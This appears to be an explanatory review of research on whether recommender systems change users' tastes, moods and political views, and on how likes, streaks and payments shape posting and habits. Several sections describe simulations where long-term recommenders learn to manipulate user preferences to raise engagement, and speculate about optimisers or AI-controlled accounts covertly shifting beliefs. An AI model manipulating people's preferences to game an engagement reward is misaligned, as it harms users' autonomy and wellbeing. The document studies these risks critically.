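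They tested this on simulated users who adapted their tastes to what they expected the feed to offer. The table shows each recommender's total engagement and how the items its users chose scored against the two reference points.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
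| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but with items its users would originally have found worthless. The one-step recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-term recommender stayed much closer to what people had wanted at the start.

Engagement was about 30% lower, at 5.28 rather than 7.49, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The loss was about 14% when they trained both versions on a model of users learned from records, as a company would have to. It would be very hard to persuade a company that celebrates gains of a tenth of a percent to accept either loss.

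All three simulations find changes in users that their designers built in. Krueger and colleagues say that change occurs in their news service "by construction". Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed their users to polarise, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. So these studies provide no evidence that real people change in these ways. They do show that if people's tastes respond like this, standard training methods can discover and exploit that response without an engineer specifying the strategy.

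### Russell's hypothesis

The best-known claim of this kind comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argues that a system built to maximise clicks will change people's preferences so that they become more predictable, rather than simply present things they like to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, which suggests that feeds would push users towards extremes. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage, calls the claim bold and surprising, and asks what supports it.

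The claim is best treated as a hypothesis, because several things would have to be true. Users would have to click reliably on something the platform can supply in quantity. Predictability alone is of little use to a platform, since a user who reliably ignores everything is also predictable. People with extreme views would have to be more reliable clickers than people with moderate views or a harmless hobby. The system would also have to optimise for more than the next click, or be shaped by an outer selection process that does. Russell describes a system that maximises the probability of a click, which does not by itself imply optimisation over a long period.

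Franklin (2022), in slides for an AI safety workshop, makes a similar claim about predictability. He says the changes are often unintended but suit the systems' owners, and that the harm they do is hard to measure. Russell co-wrote both papers by Carroll and colleagues. Their 2022 paper says nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### Do real feeds meet the conditions?

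Some deployed systems have long-term objectives. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe a reinforcement-learning system at YouTube that chose among millions of videos. It summarised each user's history as a list of numbers, which it updated after each interaction. It was designed to maximise the sum of present and discounted future rewards, based on signals such as clicks and viewing time. This closely matches the second objective. But the system only nominated candidates for other software to rank, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that it did not run the whole recommender.

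The training method limited the system further. The system learned from records that other recommenders had produced, so training gave more weight to choices that the new policy would make more often than they did. A full correction would also have reweighted what happened after each choice, but the engineers left this out because it made the estimates too erratic. As a result, the system credited each video with the engagement that had followed under the old recommenders. In the click example, if those recommenders mostly showed A, a first showing of B would earn little credit, because few users would have gone on to see B twice more. A plan that increases engagement only after several coordinated steps would be hard to discover this way.

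Newer systems remove some of these limits. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) corrects for several successive choices, but only within a single session. Wu and colleagues' ranking system, which YouTube has fully launched, goes further. It estimates how much more future reward the platform can expect if a user clicks a video than if she leaves the page, and it counts her returns through other parts of the site. But it assumes that only the item she clicks affects what happens later. If B won her over just by appearing on the screen, the system would attribute the change to the wrong cause or miss it.

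Wu and colleagues say their objective is long-term satisfaction. Optimizing for this instead of clicks would help against clickbait, which people regret. It offers less protection against shifts in users' preferences, because a user whose tastes have changed may be entirely satisfied with the new material.

Other companies try to increase return visits or total time spent. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) uses reinforcement learning to optimize retention directly at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Kuaishou engineers call time spent in the app their most important metric in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). They found that training on real user feedback tended to increase this time, whereas training on a model's estimate of what users valued did more to increase interactions such as likes.

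Even a company whose software optimizes only for the next click may select for long-term effects through A/B tests, in which it randomly assigns users to different versions and keeps the one that performs best. Each user normally stays with the same version during a test, so if that version changes her, her later behavior counts toward its results. The test has to last long enough for these effects to show. In the click example, B would lose a three-round test but win a ten-round one.

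Repeated tests thus resemble the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. So does automated tuning, which Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou have used to set their ranking weights, according to Wu and colleagues. The resemblance is only partial, because population-based training copies everything a successful learner has learned, while most tuning adjusts a few settings. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between environments, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in their simple tests but not in the simulated news service. A company could do something similar by regularly reshuffling users between versions.

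### Recommenders built on language models

Since 2025, companies have begun to build recommenders from large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *PLUM* (2025) adapts one for YouTube, and *GenRec* (2026) describes one that ranks programmes at Netflix. So far the measured gains are small. *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026) reports a live test in which viewing time rose by 0.37% and total time in the app by 0.09%. *Tokens are All You Need* (2026) found that what it calls satisfied engagement rose by 0.06% to 0.09% across YouTube, and describes these increases as substantial shifts in daily behaviour at that scale.

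A recommender can increase viewing by matching users' existing tastes better, so more viewing does not show that their tastes have changed. Better matching probably explains most of the increase at Snapchat, where the new model also did better on past data. The new model could not have influenced the behavior recorded in that data, so its improvement there must come from better prediction.

Language models might matter more for planning. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models to Overcome Recommender System* (2025) discusses using them to simulate a user's future behaviour and estimate her long-term value. A model that had learned enough about people from text might predict that she would come to like B, even if no user had ever seen it three times. If accurate, such simulations would remove one of the main obstacles to far-sighted influence. Carroll and colleagues' method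 needs the same kind of prediction, so a company could also use them to find and avoid preference shifts.

*CORAL* (2026) puts a language-model agent in charge of adjusting a working recommender. The agent repeatedly intervenes, observes the measurable effects and uses them to decide what to do next. It can also form theories about why an intervention worked. Whether it would favour changing users depends on how long it waits before judging a result and on whether its instructions include a measure of what users wanted beforehand.

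Users' tastes can change for reasons other than an algorithm's incentives, so even good evidence of a change would not establish its cause. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues that many problems people blame on algorithms arise from software and human behaviour together. American politicians, for instance, learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Experiments that alter real feeds can isolate the effect of a ranking rule, but researchers must still distinguish a lasting change in taste from a temporary response to what users see.

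### Which changes are illegitimate?

People acquire new tastes all the time, often with help from others, and some are glad of it. Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain why it is hard to write a rule that separates welcome changes from unwelcome ones. In their main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if a feed shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as they come in will convert him if it has at least three rounds.

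Most people would say that the original Bob should decide. But the numbers would be the same if the feed had introduced a reluctant teenager to exercise and she had come to love it, so a rule for who should decide has to draw on something other than the mathematics.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find serious problems with all of them. Judging by a person's original preferences can trap her in them and make her miserable. Derek, another of their characters, longs to be a poet but would hate the life, and a system that judged by his original ambition would keep pushing him towards it. Judging by final preferences lets a system change a person into someone who approves of what it did, and training chatbots on their users' approval carries a similar risk. Comparing users with how they would have developed without the system avoids some of these problems, but it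 rules out help that would make them develop better. The 2022 simulations used a random feed for this comparison, which is not a natural way to develop tastes.

The most cautious objective allows influence only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. Under this objective, the system would do nothing in Bob's case. The same rule would probably also block much education.

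Kasirzadeh and Evans define the exploitation of user tampering by how a system chooses its recommendations rather than by the outcome. Under their definition, a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. In the click example, a far-sighted system meets this definition because it shows B only because B changes the user. A one-step system that happened to show B while testing random items does not, even though the user ends up the same.

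The definition would include some good products. A language course sets dull exercises today because they change what the learner will be able to enjoy next month. The learner signed up for that change, however, while few people open a video app to change which videos they like. Those who do want a change, perhaps to broaden their taste in music, could tell the app. A language model could also ask users which of their new interests they want to keep, although their changed tastes could by then influence their answers.

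## Do ranked feeds change feelings and beliefs?

The simulated users in the studies above changed because their designers had programmed them to. Researchers have tested whether real users change by altering the feeds of randomly chosen people on Facebook, Instagram and X (Twitter until 2023). Ranking clearly changes what people see, and it can change how they feel while they scroll. Its effects on political opinions are smaller, and researchers found none in some experiments.

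Many of these studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of a group to above 54% of it.

### Moods

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread through text (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). In one group, any friend's post that contained a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time the user loaded the feed. In a second group, the same happened to posts with negative words. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

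People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words per thousand. People who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.7 fewer negative words and 0.6 more positive words per thousand. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. The change in how much people wrote was more noticeable, with those who saw fewer positive posts writing 3.3% fewer words overall.

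Kramer and colleagues argue that even their smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. That total is large because Facebook had so many users, and no individual user would have noticed the difference. Word counts are also a poor measure of mood. A program that counts words treats "not happy" as positive, and someone may hold back a joke when her friends seem gloomy without feeling any worse.

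The study became notorious because Facebook had not asked users for permission. Kramer and colleagues treated acceptance of the site's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them worked or studied, decided that its ethics rules did not cover the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, defended publishing the paper and noted that a private company had no duty to follow the federal rules on research. But he was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out.

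A later experiment asked people directly how they felt. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 election campaign and completed the study. They installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and passed it to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged any post with at least four.

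The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. In short surveys placed among the posts, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more hostile posts reported about 5 points more anger and 4 points more sadness than their control group.

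A survey the day after the experiment found no significant differences in emotion. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the feelings probably did not last. But the later survey used a coarser scale, on which people reported how often they had felt each emotion during the week, so it may have missed a small effect.

### What the algorithm picks

If people engage most with posts that upset them, a feed tuned for engagement will routinely upset them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm had chosen and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the posts in random order, rated how each one made them feel, and said whether they wanted to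 see others like it.

The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the newest posts, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political posts. They were also more hostile towards the other party (0.24 SD). Readers felt angrier after reading them (0.27 SD) and thought worse of their political opponents (0.17 SD), although they also felt slightly happier (0.12 SD).

Participants wanted the algorithm's choices slightly more than the newest posts overall (0.06 SD), but they wanted its political choices less (0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer. For politics, then, what kept people engaged differed from what they said they wanted, but the algorithm did a reasonable job of finding other posts they wanted.

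Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten posts each person had rated most highly. Its posts were less angry and less partisan than those in the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it left out posts from the other side. The share of posts attacking the reader's opponents stayed about the same, and readers did not feel significantly warmer towards those opponents. Because the researchers had only about twenty posts to choose from, they could not test whether people would have welcomed more civil posts by their opponents.

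Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with people's values rather than their wishes for particular posts. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about values such as tradition, independence and helping others. The accounts people followed tended to express values they shared, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 (1 would mean the same order of priorities, and −1 the reverse). Among the values those accounts expressed, the algorithm tended slightly to promote the ones users cared about less, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

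Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the reason. People often reply to posts they object to, and the ranking formula that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argued with conservative posts would therefore see more of them. There is little evidence for this explanation. It comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and replies are only 6.8% of engagement.

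These studies account for whom people follow, but on YouTube much of what people watch depends on which recommendations they click. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) uses automated accounts to separate the effect of users' choices from the effect of the recommendations. Several bots first watch the same videos from a real user's history in the same order, so YouTube has identical information about all of them. One bot then keeps copying the user, while the others pick from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. For example, if the user's videos average 0.6 on a scale of partisanship and a rule-following bot's average 0.4, the user's choices account for the difference of 0.2.

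On average, the rule-following bots watched less partisan material than the users they had started out copying. The gap was larger for people who watched a lot of partisan videos. YouTube's recommendations were more moderate than these users' own choices, which is evidence against the popular idea that the recommender pushes unwilling viewers towards extremes. The result doesn't refute Stuart Russell's hypothesis that algorithms change people's tastes, because a bot has no tastes to change. The real users had also been on YouTube before the experiment started, and earlier recommendations may have influenced their later choices.

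*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an experiment that put about two million Twitter users on a chronological feed. The researchers found that Twitter's ranking algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but they found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups.

### Political attitudes

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and outside academics ran the largest experiments on attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months, from late September to late December. One of the main outcomes they measured was affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the opposing one.

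The new feeds greatly changed what people saw and did. Users spent much less time on both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of what people saw on Facebook. Uncivil posts fell by almost half, while posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, views on political issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

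The study was designed to detect effects on affective polarisation as small as 0.03 SD. In the United States, affective polarisation grew by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, or about 0.026 SD a year on average. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect as large as an average year's growth, but it makes a much larger effect over those few months unlikely.

Other experiments in the same project had similar results. One hid all reshared posts, and another cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third. Neither measurably affected polarisation, although people who saw no reshared posts knew less about the news. Iyer quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, saying that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Wagner also considered the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

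In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that Facebook changed its algorithm during the experiment. Guess and colleagues did not report that the company had made 63 temporary emergency ("break-glass") changes to its feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in the months after the election. The experiment had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. A considerable part of that difference may have come from the emergency changes.

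Those changes probably don't explain the whole difference in untrustworthy content between the two feeds. Even if they caused the entire 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, removing them would leave the ranked feed with about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. This estimate is rough because the two studies define "untrustworthy" differently. The objection matters less for the finding on attitudes, but it does mean that Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm.

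Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect on feelings towards the other party, which they measured with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). After a week with fewer hostile posts, people rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did. After a week with more hostile posts, people rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with three years or more of change in American polarisation. The estimates are imprecise, however. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and an effect at the low end would be compatible with what Guess and colleagues found.

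The reranking had no statistically significant effect on visits, likes or reposts, but the study was too small to rule one out. People who saw extra hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group, and even that twofold difference was not significant. If reranking does turn out to have no effect on these measures, a platform could show less hostility without losing engagement.

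### Switching an algorithm on

In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this to run an experiment without the company's help. They paid American users to stay on a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had used the chronological feed before the study and the rest had used the ranked one, so the experiment could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

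The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. The figures are differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
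| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current news, switching it on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Neither switch significantly changed which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

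Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, while posts from news organisations were 58% less common. People who had switched to the ranked feed also began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

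This could explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect. People who follow an activist they found through the ranked feed will still see that activist's posts after they switch back to the chronological feed. The Facebook and Instagram users in the 2020 experiment had also been on ranked feeds beforehand, and they kept the friends, pages and groups they had added there.

The explanation is plausible but rests on small numbers. Only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed, and the researchers had lists of followed accounts for 556 of them. The 3.7-point difference in following conservative accounts amounts to about ten people. Those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default, and may have reacted differently for that reason. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the difference between switching the ranked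 feed on and switching it off, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it.

If the influence comes from the accounts people follow, leaving a platform should do more than changing how it orders posts. The evidence is mixed. In a 2018 experiment, paying people to leave Facebook for a month reduced a general measure of polarisation. About half of that reduction came from a question about what news people had seen, and their feelings towards the parties did not change significantly. In 2020, researchers paid thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. Gauthier and colleagues note that this appeared to reduce net support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

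### Why the results differ

One reason is that X is more political than Facebook. About 14% of what Facebook users in the 2020 control group saw was political, compared with about half of the posts Gauthier and colleagues collected from X's ranked feed. Changing the order of posts can't change people's politics much if few of the posts are political.

The treatments also differed in how precisely they changed the feed. Switching to chronological order changes many things at once. On Facebook it reduced incivility and increased untrustworthy content, and the effects of these two changes on attitudes could have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts, so they had a better chance of detecting the effect of those posts.

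Some attitudes are also easier to change than others. Most people have supported the same party for years and heard the arguments for and against it many times. A criminal investigation or a foreign leader is newer to them, so a few weeks of posts may supply much of what they know about it. This fits the results on X, where the algorithm affected views of current events but not party loyalty. The timing of the questions also matters. Milli and colleagues asked for reactions immediately after each post, whereas Guess and colleagues surveyed people's general attitudes over several months.

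None of the experiments that measured political attitudes changed anyone's feed for longer than three months, although many people have used ranked feeds for a decade or more. Long-term effects can't be estimated by multiplying the short-term ones, because an effect of 2.1 degrees a week would come to about 110 degrees in a year, on a 100-degree scale. The effects must level off or fade at some point, but these studies were too short to show when.

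Changing one person's feed also leaves everyone else's unchanged. Politicians and activists learn which posts the algorithm promotes and write more of them, so a participant who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts written to do well in the ranked one. This influence affects both groups in the experiment, so comparing them cannot reveal it. An algorithm could make a whole country's politics angrier while an experiment of this kind found no effect. Testing for that would require changing the feeds of entire communities and comparing them with other communities.

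National trends suggest that ranked feeds are not the main cause of American polarisation, even if their effects across the network are larger than experiments on individuals can detect. Polarisation in America was rising long before social media existed, and from 1996 to 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Other countries use the same platforms but show no consistent increase. These trends provide less evidence about other beliefs, such as views on a war or an investigation.

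### Ranking with a political aim

Most of these experiments measure side effects of ranking for engagement. The results on X do not show that anyone intended to make users more conservative. Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-leaning content before Elon Musk bought the company, and the experiment took place about a year before he endorsed Trump.

Facebook intended its emergency changes to show people less news from untrustworthy sources, and those sources' share of news views fell. This is good evidence that a platform can direct what a population sees, but not that it can direct what people believe. Bagchi and colleagues point out that the public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. A company with worse motives could make similar changes just as quietly.

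Political advertisers deliberately try to influence beliefs and votes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes an experiment that removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 election. Among the 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in the experiment, this had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. The result is a reason not to assume that deliberate persuasion works better than accidental influence. But campaigns mostly targeted people who already supported them, and fundraising advertisements were the most common kind, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well advertisements could convert opponents.

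Piccardi and colleagues came closest to ranking posts for their effect on an attitude. They chose a kind of post that they expected to make people dislike the other party, then used an extension to move those posts up or down the feed. About three-quarters of participants said afterwards that they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience on X. This kind of influence can evidently work without users noticing it, at least for a week.

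Their extension, however, followed a fixed rule. A system built to change beliefs could instead learn which posts moved a particular person. The short surveys in the feed already provide most of what such a system would need. Each participant answered about thirteen questions about the opposing party over ten days, and a learning algorithm could use those answers as its reward instead of clicks. It might find sequences of posts that change people's feelings far more than simply adding hostile posts does. Or people's feelings about the parties might hardly move whatever it shows them, as most of the experiments on Facebook suggest.

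None of these experiments tested such an optimiser. A test would also raise the same dispute over consent as the Facebook emotion study, because researchers would have to tell participants that software was going to try to change their political views. Participants might then resist, in which case the result would underestimate how much the software could change the views of users who had not been told.

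## How do likes, streaks and bonuses shape behaviour?

Software can reward what people do as well as choose what they see. Reward design means arranging payments, points, praise or approval so that people repeat a chosen behaviour. Likes cost a platform almost nothing and affect how often people post and how much outrage they express, though the measured effects are small. Payments can change behaviour much more.

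### How rewards teach

People tend to repeat actions that bring rewards and drop those that don't. Psychologists describe this with a simple rule. After each action, a person compares the reward with what she expected, then adjusts her expectation by a fraction of the difference:

$$\hat R_{t+1} = \hat R_t + \alpha\,(R_t - \hat R_t).$$

Here $\hat R_t$ is the reward she expects from action $t$, $R_t$ is the reward she gets, and the difference in brackets is the surprise. The learning rate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 she would never learn, and at 1 only her latest reward would count.

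*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to predict how long people wait between posts. In the simplest version of the model, the average wait is a constant divided by the number of likes the person expects. The constant reflects the effort of posting quickly. Suppose a user has a learning rate of 0.2 and a constant of 240. She expects 10 likes, so she waits an average of 240/10 = 24 hours. Her next three posts get 20, 20 and 5 likes.

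| Post | Likes expected | Likes received | Surprise | New expectation | Average wait before next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | +10 | 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12 | 20 hours |
| 2 | 12 | 20 | +8 | 12 + 0.2 × 8 = 13.6 | 17.6 hours |
| 3 | 13.6 | 5 | −8.6 | 13.6 − 0.2 × 8.6 = 11.9 | 20.2 hours |

If every later post got 20 likes, she would come to expect nearly 20, and her wait would settle at about 12 hours. By then 20 likes would no longer surprise her, so she would speed up further only if her posts got more than that.

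A prompt reward usually teaches more than a delayed one, because it is clearer which action earned it. Unpredictable rewards can make a behaviour more persistent. In laboratory experiments, animals that got food for only some of their lever presses usually kept pressing for longer after the food stopped than animals that had got it every time. One explanation is that the first group had already gone through many stretches without food, so the end of the food seemed like another one. The simple rule doesn't account for this, because it lowers expectations by the same fraction after every unrewarded press, whatever came before. Turner and colleagues suggest that the irregular rewards of social media might strengthen habits in people, but did not test this.

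### Do people post for likes?

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) fitted a similar model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening. In the model, posting takes effort but waiting means missing out on likes, so people should post sooner when likes are plentiful.

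The data fitted this prediction. When Instagram users had recently been getting likes at a high rate, they waited about 18% (roughly eight hours) less between posts. On the three forums, the reductions were 8%, 16% and 18%. For about 70% of the Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than one in which likes had no influence.

These figures alone do not prove that likes cause people to post. Someone on holiday may take better pictures, post more of them and get more likes for each. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. Participants waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. This is good evidence that likes affect how often people post, but the effect was modest given that the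 average number of likes differed more than threefold.

The likes in this experiment supposedly came from other participants, but software chose the numbers at random. An AI system that controlled many accounts could fake approval in the same way, without persuading real people to give it.

Turner and colleagues compared seven models on posts by 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined reward learning with habit, a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace regardless of likes. They fitted the data better than Lindström and colleagues' model. Younger people and women adjusted their posting more in response to likes, while frequent posters relied more on habit. The link between habit and posting frequency was weak, accounting for about 1% of the variation between users.

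People who use a platform out of habit are easier to keep there but harder to redirect with rewards. Turner and colleagues suggest that changing the interface might influence these users more than changing the likes they receive. They found no relationship between how strongly users responded to rewards and their wellbeing.

### Rewarding outrage

Likes might also teach people what to post. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin et al., 2021) tested this using 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the other half about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from a plane. The researchers trained software to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a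 wish to punish.

They then checked whether likes and shares for outrage on one day predicted more outrage the next. Their analysis allowed for how much each user tweeted, how many followers she had, how much outrage she had expressed over the past week and how much feedback her other tweets received. Doubling the feedback for outrage, for example from a user's usual 5 likes and shares per tweet to 10, predicted 2% to 3% more outrage the next day.

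Brady and colleagues argue that this small effect could build up over time, but it would not simply compound. Ten successive daily increases of this size would require feedback to double ten times, from 5 likes and shares to 5,120. They found the effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because those people had already learned what their followers liked.

The Twitter data cannot establish cause, so Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through a simulated feed, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more and more often. In the second, some participants got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those instead, which suggests that likes can discourage outraged posts as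 well as encourage them.

However, participants were told to collect likes, so the experiments show that people can work out what an audience approves of, but not how much they would change their posts to please it without that instruction. The experiments also measured what people chose to post, and someone can post an angry message without feeling angry.

A platform can influence this learning without giving any likes itself. Its ranking algorithm controls how many people see a post, which limits how many can like it. If the algorithm shows outraged posts to twice as many people, the people who write them will probably get more approval for outrage, even if readers are no angrier than before. A system could use the same method to encourage any other kind of post it can recognise.

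### Habit and self-control

Likes may also keep people on an app longer than they intended. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment to measure how much of their social media use people would rather avoid. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers divide addiction into habit formation, in which using something today increases the desire for it later, and a lack of self-control, in which people plan to cut down but give in when the time comes. Habit formation need not be harmful, since someone who practises the piano every day may come to enjoy it more. But it makes a lack of self-control worse, because each lapse increases the temptation to lapse again.

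To measure habit, researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used it 12 minutes a day less than the control group. They were no longer being paid to hold back, so the remaining difference is evidence of habit.

To measure self-control, the researchers let another group set daily time limits on their own phones. A person who always kept to her plans would gain nothing from a limit, because she could just close the app. Using the feature was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the group used it, and average app use across the whole group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

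Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model, which attributed 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems made worse by habit. This is more than twice the reduction the limits produced, so the figure depends partly on the model's assumptions. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

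The participants had answered Facebook advertisements, so they may differ from other Americans, although adjusting for age and similar characteristics made the estimate larger. The study took place during the pandemic and before short videos became so widespread. The researchers measured time on whole apps, so they could not tell how much overuse comes from likes in particular.

### Do people want these rewards?

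Some evidence supports the objection that people know what these apps offer and use them because they enjoy it. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and most thought their phones made their lives better. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year in lost value. They also cite estimates that a single platform can give its American users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year, beyond anything they pay.

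Cutting down also had modest benefits. Paying people to use social media less raised an overall measure of their wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

Users' demand for time limits is the best evidence against the objection, because it reflects their own choices rather than a researcher's view of what is good for them. It suggests that many people value social media but want to use it less than they do. The experiment probably overstates how many people would set limits unprompted, since its surveys guided participants through setting them. Most platforms and phones already offer limits, but few people use them.

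People may also not fully understand the choice they are making. Participants consistently underestimated how much they would use social media in future. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), the original paper on the experiment, also found evidence that people pay little attention to how today's use affects tomorrow's. Someone can therefore choose to open an app for ten minutes without realising that this can lead to a habit.

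People also stay on social media because others use it. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Bursztyn and others in which users valued social media when they considered only their own access. Once the researchers counted the harm to people who were left out, the overall value became negative. Some users would prefer that the platform didn't exist, but stay because leaving alone would cut them off from their friends.

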